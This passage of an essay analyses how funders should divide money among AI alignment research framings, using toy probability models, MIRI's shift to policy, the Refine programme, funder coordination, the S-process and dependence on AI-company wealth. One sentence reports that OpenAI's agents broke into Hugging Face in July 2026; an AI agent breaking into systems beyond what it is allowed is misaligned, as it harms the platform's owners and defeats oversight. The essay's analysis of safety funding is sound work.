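### What a shared failure does to the split

Let q be the probability that framings A, B and C all fail together for a common reason. The chance of success becomes

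(1 − q) × the sum of p_i × (1 − exp(−x_i/k))

where p_i is now the probability that framing i is right if there is no shared failure. The factor 1 − q reduces what every dollar achieves in A, B and C by the same proportion. It therefore doesn't change the best split among them, which is still $67 million for A, $33 million for B and nothing for C out of $100 million. With q = 0.8, a figure stipulated for illustration like the others, that split succeeds 0.2 × 58.8% = 11.8% of the time.

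Suppose we add an outside framing, D, which can be right only if A, B and C are all wrong. It has an 8% chance of being right and the same k of $50 million. The three original framings now have overall chances of 12%, 6% and 2%, so D is a better bet than B. The best split is about $52 million for A, $17 million for B, nothing for C and $31 million for D, which gives a 13.2% chance of success.

| Chance of a shared failure (q) | Best split between A / B / C / D ($M, rounded) | Success with the best split | Success without D |
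|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67 / 33 / 0 / 0 | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| 50% | 67 / 32 / 0 / 1 | 29.4% | 29.4% |
| 80% | 52 / 17 / 0 / 31 | 13.2% | 11.8% |
| 90% | 40 / 5 / 0 / 54 | 8.9% | 5.9% |
| 95% | 25 / 0 / 0 / 75 | 7.4% | 2.9% |

A funder who gives Soares's picture 20%, as one researcher did, should give D nothing if the outsider's chance is still 8%. D should start to receive money when q reaches about 49%. A should keep some funding until q is above about 98%, because the first dollars spent on A still buy more than the last dollars spent on a crowded D. Even someone who mostly accepts the objection therefore has reason to fund a framing they expect to fail.

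The objection lowers the chance of success much more than the hedge restores it. Moving from no shared failure to q = 0.8 reduces that chance by 47 percentage points, and D restores 1.4. That is still an improvement of about an eighth for the same money, and a funder who decided everything was hopeless and stopped hedging would lose that improvement.

The gain also depends on D's cost. D should get no funding if progress in it costs more than about 2.6 times as much as in A or B, or if it has a start-up cost above about $16 million while A and B are already running. D must also not share the failure common to the other framings. A framing that does share it gets multiplied by 1 − q like the rest, however unusual its vocabulary.

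### A minority framing aimed at the core

The most direct candidate for D is research on whatever the objectors say everyone else is missing. A funder can look for it by using Soares's test, asking whether an agenda would solve the hard part if it succeeded on its own terms. This separates research that is unlikely to work from research that wouldn't matter even if it did. A funder can apply the test without sharing Soares's opinion of any particular agenda.

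The difficulty with funding work on the core problem is its cost. Soares named a few MIRI-supported theorists who seemed to be working on relevant confusions about minds, but he guessed that they would need a century at the previous decade's pace. He thought that if there were fifty such people instead of three to six, one of them might find an idea that leads to a solution. This supports making a large grant or a long one, but the deadline may not allow for either.

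Wentworth would recruit different people. He thinks the core problems require roughly the technical skill of a physics PhD, and that the student groups many newcomers come from don't select for it. One reviewer disputed his account of those newcomers' backgrounds. But a funder could test his idea cheaply by paying a few physicists to work on the problems for a year, then asking established researchers, including some who disagree with Wentworth, whether the physicists had made any initial progress.

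If objectors disagree about what the core difficulty is, a single grant to an outside framing covers only part of what most framings miss. A team that solved the problem of tampered sensors might still have no answer to a sharp left turn.

### A search for new framings

The right framing may not exist yet. In *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Lau and colleagues are hopeful about finding it. They estimate that the field has done only a few thousand person-years of work, mostly on a handful of approaches, so a new angle is more likely to succeed than in a mature science. They point to public-key cryptography, which rests on a few ideas, including that some mathematical operations are easy to do but hard to reverse.

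Refine aimed to produce researchers with radically different agendas of their own. Adam Shimi ran it in 2022 at Conjecture, an AI company in London, with money from the Long-Term Future Fund. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) explains that nearly every training programme paired newcomers with established researchers, who passed on their own way of seeing the problem along with their advice. People who tried to start alone got almost no feedback.

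Five people took part for three months. They spent two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and how alignment researchers reason, then ten weeks proposing ideas, getting criticism and writing up what they had learned. Shimi was a generalist mentor and had no agenda for them to join. Five established researchers, including Wentworth, agreed to judge at least some of the results.

Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) scores Refine at zero out of five by the programme's own standard. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from existing work. One was still developing an agenda, one had moved into building up the field, and one wanted more training first. The participants had published about 25 posts, and all said they would highly recommend the programme.

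Shimi blamed the recruitment first. He had advertised on websites and chat groups that the existing community used, so he was never going to recruit a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected more strongly for people ready to work independently, and had participants look for flaws in models of alignment from the start. The preparatory reading may also have been a problem. It was five posts by well-known alignment researchers, including Soares's on the sharp left turn, so participants began with the framings they were supposed to get away from. But a newcomer who has read none of this may spend three months repeating a known mistake.

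Five people are a very small sample. If each had a 13% chance of producing a new agenda, a group of five would produce none about half the time. In the example, suppose D doesn't exist yet and q is 0.8. A $1 million search is then worth paying for if it has more than about a 4.5% chance of finding a framing as good as D, and a $5 million search needs about a 24% chance. A programme the size of Refine could therefore fail most of the time and still be a good bet, but success would mean finding a framing with an 8% chance of being right, which is a higher standard than "radically different".

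Shimi also came to doubt the goal of creating new researchers. He thought it could be a way of leaving the next generation to work out what solving alignment requires, which is the hard question. He ended the programme after one cohort to work on that question himself. If the deadline is early, the next generation may not have time to answer it.

### Work to gain time

If nobody knows what the right research is, a funder can pay for more time to find out. In 2022 Soares thought this was unlikely to work. He believed the chance for AI companies to cooperate had passed around 2015, and that officials couldn't tell real solutions from bad ones.

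MIRI changed its mind within about a year. In December 2020 it had said that its main research push since 2017 had largely failed. Then, in 2023, the public and policymakers took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. Bourgon, its chief executive, describes attending a US Senate forum where everyone was first asked for their probability of doom. MIRI made policy and communications its first priority, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people. Bourgon says such efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but every other plan seemed even less likely to. If governments won't agree to a halt, he wants them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later.

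By the end of 2025, MIRI was doing only a small amount of technical alignment research. It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, mostly on governance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes the treaty MIRI's governance team wants, which would stop dangerous advances while leaving today's safe applications available. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) lists six further papers from the team. Money isn't the obvious constraint for now. The same announcement reports $10 million from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, in addition to $3.4 million from the fundraiser.

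In the example, taking $10 million from the best split with D lowers the chance of success by about 0.9 percentage points. If a long halt would raise the chance of success to 50%, the money is better spent on policy as long as it makes such a halt at least 2.3 percentage points more likely. Nobody can measure an effect that small. MIRI reports that several members of Congress found the book valuable, but MIRI is asking for donations, and such praise is much weaker evidence of progress than a treaty would be.

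Extra time is useful under almost any framing, so this is the broadest of the outside bets, but somebody still has to use the time. Soares and Yudkowsky think people should first enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to their smarter successors. One of their colleagues dissented in the same strategy update, arguing that MIRI is still best at research and that technical evidence would persuade regulators and AI companies better than philosophical arguments. A commenter feared that MIRI would have little political influence and would put people off technical work, in which case the hedge would weaken the bets it was meant to protect.

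### When researchers converge

Agreement among researchers can be a good sign, although the objection assumes it is a warning. Wentworth said that he and two other theorists had started from extremely different directions and ended up on basically the same problem, the origin of the concepts people use to describe the world. One reader concluded from this that researchers shouldn't seek a different approach just for the sake of diversity.

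When researchers converge on one problem, the case for concentrating funding on it depends on how independently they reached it. Suppose a problem has a 30% chance of being the core difficulty, and a researcher is three times as likely to settle on it when it is the core as when it isn't. If three researchers settle on it independently, the chance rises to 92%. If two of them were following the first, their choices add no evidence and the chance rises only to 56%. A funder dividing $100 million between this problem and a single rival, again with k = $50 million, should put everything into this problem in the first case and about $56 million in the second.

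Alignment researchers read the same forums and often have the same mentors, so the second figure will usually be closer to the truth. Researchers who agree on a problem can also still disagree about how to solve it. A funder persuaded by the convergence could put all the money into one problem and still fund several incompatible approaches to it, as Soares asked.

### Evidence that alignment is hard

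AISI argues that evidence that alignment is hard would be useful even if all the Alignment Project's bets failed. This point also responds to the objection. Lau and colleagues note that researchers have no widely accepted argument that alignment is easy or that it is hard.

But failure alone doesn't show that alignment is hard. If Soares is right, the funded research fails because it never addressed the core difficulty, so its failure isn't evidence of how hard that difficulty is. Worse, success on the easier problems could look like evidence that alignment is going well. Soares also doesn't expect people to get much more warning before the turn than they already have. Useful evidence that alignment is hard would have to come from a proof that some class of methods can't work, or from capable people who attacked the central difficulty and can explain what stopped them. Alice had begun to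 form such an explanation when she gave up.

Somebody then has to act on it, and companies that want to build the technology have a reason to prefer experts who say it can be built safely. Wentworth imagines the head of an AI company who consults one pessimist and one relative optimist, then adopts a distorted version of the optimist's view as company policy. Governments have less at stake in any one system, but AISI, which is part of the British government, can't stop an American or Chinese company.

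The best split with D fails about 87% of the time. Suppose one failure in five produces convincing evidence, in time, that the problem is hard, someone with the power to delay AI does so in one of ten such cases, and the delay gives a 50% chance of success. The evidence then adds about 0.9 percentage points to the overall chance of success. If decision-makers acted in three of ten cases, it would add 2.6 points, more than D adds. A funder who counts on this benefit should therefore ask governments and companies, before the research starts, which finding would make them hold back a system, and then pay someone to look for it.

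## Coordination among funders and filling gaps

Before paying for such a search, a funder should find out whether somebody else is already funding one. The examples so far have mostly treated one funder's budget as all the money in the field. But the chance of solving alignment depends on how much each framing receives from all funders combined, so funders can each divide their own money sensibly and still leave the field's total funding badly divided.

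The next table uses framings A, B and C again, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, k = $50 million and $100 million in total funding. All the funders hold the same beliefs.

| Who has the $100M | What each funder does | Field's total for A / B | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One funder | $67M to A, $33M to B | $67M / $33M | 58.8% |
| Two funders with $50M each, ignoring each other | $42M to A, $8M to B | $85M / $15M | 56.9% |
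| Five funders with $20M each, ignoring each other | Everything to A | $100M / $0 | 51.9% |
| Five funders with $20M each, after talking | Three back A, two back B | $60M / $40M | 58.4% |

In the third row, each funder follows the earlier rule that B should get nothing until A has about $35 million, but mistakenly applies it to its own $20 million instead of the field's $100 million. In the last row, no funder diversifies, yet the field's result is within half a point of the best.

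A small funder should therefore support the approach that the field as a whole has underfunded. Once five funders have given A $100 million, another $1 million adds 0.16 percentage points to the chance of success if it goes to A, 0.2 if it goes to C and 0.6 if it goes to B. Even C, which a single funder with $100 million would leave out, is then a better choice than A.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher studied the same problem among researchers in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). In his model, a scientific community can attack a problem by several methods, and each method's chance of success depends on how many people work on it. If all the scientists choose the method that looks best, nobody works on the others, though the community would often do better if some scientists worked on less promising ones. Kitcher argued that ambition can help, because a scientist who wants credit for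 the solution has a reason to leave a method where many others are competing for it.

Suppose the $100 million supports 100 researchers at $1 million each, and everyone working on the successful framing has an equal chance of the credit. Researchers stop switching between framings when 91 work on A and 9 on B. The chance of success is then 55.2%, so competing for credit produces nearly half the gain that full coordination would. Too many researchers still work on A because a newcomer to A mostly takes credit from the people already there. Funders may also want credit, but they tend to copy one another, which pushes them back towards A.

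### Waiting, displacement and the most optimistic funder

Even when everyone knows about a gap, each funder may wait for another to pay. Suppose a grant to B is worth 10 units to every funder and costs the funder who makes it 4. Any of them would make the grant if nobody else could. But if two funders decide separately, each can hope the other will pay. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each pays with 60% probability, and 16% of the time neither does. With five funders, each pays only about 20% of the time, and 32% of the time nobody does. Having more potential donors can therefore make a gap less likely to be filled.

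Conditional promises reduce this problem. The Survival and Flourishing Fund introduced one kind in 2025, when Jaan Tallinn was its only funder. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), many applicants agreed to receive part of their grant only if outside donors also gave, at a set matching rate. More than a quarter of that year's $34.33 million took this form.

One funder's grant can also displace another's. Suppose a large funder with $90 million wants the field to spend $67 million on A and $33 million on B, and a small funder gives $10 million to B first. The large funder then gives B $23 million instead of $33 million, and the totals are the same as if the small funder had chosen A. The small funder can change the totals only by supporting something the large funder wouldn't, or by giving B more than the large funder wants it to have.

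In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, Mowshowitz (2024) describes applying this reasoning as one of the fund's evaluators. He admired METR's work testing frontier models but valued large grants to it less, because everyone knew the work was good and METR could raise money elsewhere. He gave more weight to groups that other funders would find hard to understand. A small funder can do the same without modeling the whole field, though a group may also struggle to raise money because its work is poor.

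The opposite danger is that a harmful grant gets made because any one of several funders can approve it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, the person who most overestimates the benefits decides for everyone. Suppose each funder's estimate of a grant's value has an independent, normally distributed error, and the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero. A single funder then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the grant worthwhile. The chance that at least one funder makes the grant is 58% with five funders and 89% with thirteen.

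A majority vote among the five would cut that figure to about 3%, but it would also reject a good grant whose merits only one funder understood. If every funder has a veto, the most pessimistic one decides whether a grant is made. If a grant is good by the same margin, nine people with vetoes would all let it through only 21% of the time. Manifund reports that the company running the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds had to correct the impression that its nine-member advisory panel could veto grants.

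The unilateralist's curse applies to grants that could do harm. If a grant can only waste money, it often helps that one enthusiastic funder can make it, because minority framings would otherwise get nothing. A funder should therefore ask why others refused before making a grant that might speed up dangerous capabilities or give false assurance, but can make other grants alone.

### Who pays for the field in late 2026

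The next table calculates shares from the amounts that Manifund expected thirteen funders to give in 2026, as of 1 November.

| Funder | What it is | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | $1,000M | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $250M | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors, with funds of its own | $200M | 11% |
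| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit, interested in misuse and cooperation between AI systems | $100M | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund for work in Europe and Asia | $100M | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds for Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | $64M | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons | Shared grant rounds for several donors | $45M | 2% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | $40M | 2% |
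| Five smaller funders | | $53M | 3% |

Economists measure concentration by squaring each funder's share, adding the squares, and taking the reciprocal. Here the result is about 3, so the field is as concentrated as if it had three equal funders.

Coefficient made about 72% of the recorded grants in 2025, so its share has fallen even though its giving has more than doubled. The fall may be smaller than it looks, because several of the 2026 figures are targets. Longview has taken down the page with its $200 million goal, and the OpenAI Foundation hadn't published a list of its AI resilience grants by November. If those two give half as much as expected, Coefficient's share would be 61%.

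Different funders may also get their money from the same source. Moskovitz is providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $63 million main round, and Lightcone Commons named him as a funder of its first round. BlueDot Impact, one of the smaller funders, received $25.6 million from Coefficient.

A single dominant funder is an advantage in the model because it sees the whole field and can choose the best split, but in practice even a funder with perfect judgment can't make every grant. A 2026 essay on the shortage of grantmakers notes that Good Ventures, the private foundation through which Tuna and Moskovitz give, can't pay for political campaigns and has little room to support lobbying. According to the essay, by early 2025 it had also stopped funding several categories of work, including research on digital minds, many think tanks outside the US, and organisations linked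 to the rationalist community, such as MIRI.

Suppose the dominant funder has $54 million of the field's $100 million and can't support B, so it gives everything to A. If the other funders do the same, the field succeeds 51.9% of the time. If they give B $33 million of their $46 million, the success rate is 58.8%, the same as if the dominant funder had no restriction. A restriction does little damage when other funders know about it and have enough money to respond. The same essay reports Coefficient's estimate that the grants it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' last dollar on AI safety. Coefficient wants to attract such donors, so the estimate isn't neutral, but it is what one would expect if a large funder had to pass up some good grants.

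These gaps can also close without a new major donor. MIRI was on the essay's list, but Moskovitz later gave it $10 million. His money now also goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, where other people decide which grants to make.

### How the S-process turns disagreement into grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks several evaluators, whom it calls recommenders, to judge the same applications without having to agree. It calls the procedure the S-process, short for "simulation process". Putting together the accounts of Mowshowitz and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, it works roughly like this:

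1. Applicants first ask for a quick Speculation Grant, which also secures them a place in the main round.
2. Each recommender draws a curve for each application, showing how much another dollar would be worth as the grant grows. For example, the first $100,000 might be very valuable and anything beyond it almost worthless.
3. The funders draw similar curves for the recommenders, which determine how much money each recommender directs.
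4. Software takes the recommenders in turn. On each turn, $1,000 of that recommender's money goes to whichever application has the highest value on their curves, given what it has received so far from everyone in the round.
5. The funders make final adjustments. A Speculation Grant counts towards an applicant's total.

Suppose three recommenders direct $100,000 each. All three value the first dollar to project X at 6 units, falling steadily to zero at $600,000. One of them values the first dollar to project Y at 10 units, falling steadily to zero at $200,000, and the other two think Y is worthless. If they averaged these valuations, X would get about $287,000 and Y about $13,000. If they instead take turns, Y's supporter spends the whole $100,000 on Y and the others spend $200,000 on X. Taking turns therefore lets a framing get funded with one convinced recommender, even if the others think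 it is worthless.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund also runs a simulated recommender that averages everyone's curves, so its published results show how much of each recommendation came from the average and how much from particular groups of recommenders. In 2025 the research group Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems was recommended for $1,014,000, nearly all of it from one group of three recommenders and none from the average. FAR.AI had support from more recommenders, but the support was weaker, and about three-quarters of its $919,000 came from the average.

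Recommenders work in a main track and in two smaller tracks that give extra weight to fairness and to freedom. In 2026 the fund expected the freedom track to direct $2 million to $4 million, but according to Manifund that track directed $31.2 million, compared with $13.5 million for the main track, $8.0 million for fairness and $10.4 million for the simulated average. The track names don't reliably show what the money supports. Mowshowitz, who served on the freedom track in 2024, favored explicitly freedom-focused applications but still funded whatever seemed best to him.

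The fourth step follows the rule from the start of this section by sending each dollar where it adds the most. But the software counts only money given in the round. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a 2026 post by one of that year's recommenders, complains that the others gave too little thought to whether their grants would displace Good Ventures' money, because nothing in the software prompted them to. So even if the recommenders coordinate with one another, as a group they could still ignore other funders, which is the mistake the five funders made.

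The poster also doubts that the curves always express what recommenders think. One experienced recommender's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than about $1.7 million. The recommender changed some of them after the poster objected. A recommender, possibly the same one, replied that the figure made more sense in context. The poster expected several people to leave the settings for matching pledges at their defaults. Applicants wait five months for a decision. The poster had 150 to 200 long applications to consider and read none in full.

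The fund's staff replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 applications, and that Speculation Grants had already paid out more than $8 million in two months. But Manifund quotes the chief executive of the company behind the fund as admitting that the 2026 process also caused "confusion and uncertainty" and delays, and that some applications its evaluators had recommended did not go forward. The critical poster still thought the grants probably achieved more than half of what a better system could have with the same money.

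### Shared rounds, regrantors and pooled money

Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026, is meant to run the same kind of process faster and for more donors. The plan is to hold a round every month, charge a 5% fee, and let selected people make immediate grants that the next round repays. It also imports applications from other funders, including Manifund, so applicants don't have to rewrite everything and donors see more of the field in one place. Tallinn offered the first round $10 million on condition that others gave $10 million, which is another way to stop funders from waiting for each other.

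Manifund says the first round was expected to give about $45 million, but Lightcone Commons had published no list of grants by 1 November. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, from the older Survival and Flourishing Fund, lists at least five of Lightcone Commons' fifteen evaluators, including Soares, Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz, among the people who can make Speculation Grants. If these five misjudge an applicant, both funds could reject that applicant for the same reason.

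Manifund relies on individual regrantors, who each decide alone. By November 2026, it had given about $7 million to around 167 projects that year, sometimes within days of a proposal. It publishes the proposals and the grants, so other funders can see what already has support. This makes it easier for funders to avoid waiting for each other or displacing each other's grants. It does little to prevent the unilateralist's curse, because a regrantor who can see that everyone else has declined may still fund the project.

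The Alignment Project pools more than £27 million from backers including Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, the Tactical Opportunities Fund, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and AWS. A single team chooses the grants, so the backers can't all fund the same project by accident. AISI organises the research areas by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and warns that an entry's length doesn't indicate its importance. Organising by discipline helps bring in neglected fields, but several disciplines can share one assumption about AI.

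Pooling also has a drawback when donors disagree, because the team that receives their money allocates it according to its own view of the field. An S-process with the same donors could preserve their disagreements. Without figures for each backer's contribution, outsiders can't tell how much the Alignment Project's funding would fall if the companies withdrew.

### Money that depends on AI companies

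Much of the money that may arrive from 2027 depends on the value of Anthropic and OpenAI. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* warns that the budget for outside scrutiny of AI companies could rise and fall with their share prices. Its example is Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to help investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Redwood had received a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient, whose money has come overwhelmingly from a Facebook fortune. TNW expects the next wave of donations to come instead from shares in the companies that grantees examine.

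Some current funders may have a stake in Anthropic. The company's 2021 announcement of its first large investment round listed Tallinn, Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic) among the investors. They may have sold their shares since, but a long-standing donor isn't necessarily an independent source of funding.

Variation in total funding does only moderate harm by itself. In the example, a field with an even chance of receiving $100 million or $200 million succeeds 69% of the time, compared with 71% for a field with a guaranteed $150 million. Building organisations that the field can't keep funding does more harm. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed along with its philanthropic fund. One commenter on the expected AI windfall recalled that people had left their jobs to start safety organisations with FTX money, and guessed that perhaps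 hundreds had made career decisions that hurt them because of it.

A good reply to the worry about share prices is that AI shares hedge against short timelines. If progress speeds up, the shares rise and safety funding grows when the field needs it most. If AI companies lose value because progress has stalled, the deadline has probably moved further away, so funding shrinks when the field has more time. But share prices can also fall because of a price war or a recession, neither of which makes the systems safer. They could also fall after a serious accident, which is the case TNW warns about. A donor can keep some of the benefit and reduce the danger by selling enough shares early to cover several years of promised grants.

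The new donors may also avoid certain framings. Another commenter feared that Anthropic's employees would mostly support technical research that can be done alongside the companies, because they assume that alignment is solvable and that building more capable models helps solve it. Someone who accepts those assumptions has little reason to fund efforts to halt AI development, or research that assumes current methods can't work. If the commenter is right, thousands of new donors could behave like the five who all backed A.

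Alexander Berger of Coefficient told Semafor, as TNW reports, that philanthropy can build safeguards faster than government and that "you don't necessarily want [AI companies] regulating themselves". He also said that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". These are good reasons to want philanthropic money, but they don't show that donors who own AI shares will choose the same grants as donors who don't. It is more reassuring that there will be many separate new donors, as long as they don't all follow the same few advisers.

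Some funding sources are already more independent of the AI industry. According to Manifund, Astralis draws on more than a dozen donors and accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees. The German investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million over three to seven years to a fund whose focus areas include loss of control and international agreements. Donors without AI shares can do the most good by supporting work that donors who hold them are likely to avoid, and can leave popular technical research to those other donors.

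### A procedure for finding a gap

A funder can look for a gap in the field's portfolio in six steps:

1. List the framings by their doubtful assumptions, as in the earlier table of what each agenda needs to be true.
2. Add up what all funders together have promised to each framing, and for how many years.
3. Work out the best split of the field's whole budget, including the new money, and compare it with the actual totals.
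4. Ask the funders who could have filled a gap why they haven't.
5. Ask whether anyone will fill it soon, and whether a new grant would lead them to give less.
6. Check that the gift, together with other people's money, would bring the agenda above its minimum viable scale.

Suppose a new funder has $10 million and the field has already given A $85 million and B $15 million. The best split of the combined $110 million is about $72 million for A and $38 million for B, so the whole $10 million should go to B. That raises the chance of success from 56.9% to 60.9%. A funder who considered only its own $10 million would give it to A, which raises the chance to 58.9%, half the gain.

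The second step is the hardest because the records are very incomplete. Trace, a database that Manifund launched in August 2026, covers $3.5 billion in AI safety grants from more than 800 funders, but it has details for only 9% of the Tactical Opportunities Fund's estimated giving. Coefficient's public list omits its $160 million grant to Resolution, so a funder who relied on that list might wrongly conclude that theory had very little funding. Making a few phone calls to the largest funders would correct more errors than spending another month searching the databases.

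Some funders publish information that can help others find funding gaps. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists recommendations that Tallinn's budget did not cover. The list reflects the judgment of that fund's recommenders, so it may miss a framing that none of them understands.

How a new funder should respond to a gap depends on why other funders left it. If they haven't heard of an agenda, or their rules forbid funding it, the gap is a good opportunity. If they have no one who can judge the work, the new funder may first have to find someone who can. If several of them examined the agenda separately and thought it would do harm, the new funder is probably the optimist in the unilateralist's curse and should have a specific reason to think the others made a mistake.

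For the fifth step, the funder can announce a grant before making it and offer to pay half if someone else pays the rest. A large funder can help by publishing which work it has decided not to support and why, because smaller funders otherwise learn about a gap only when a research group runs out of money.
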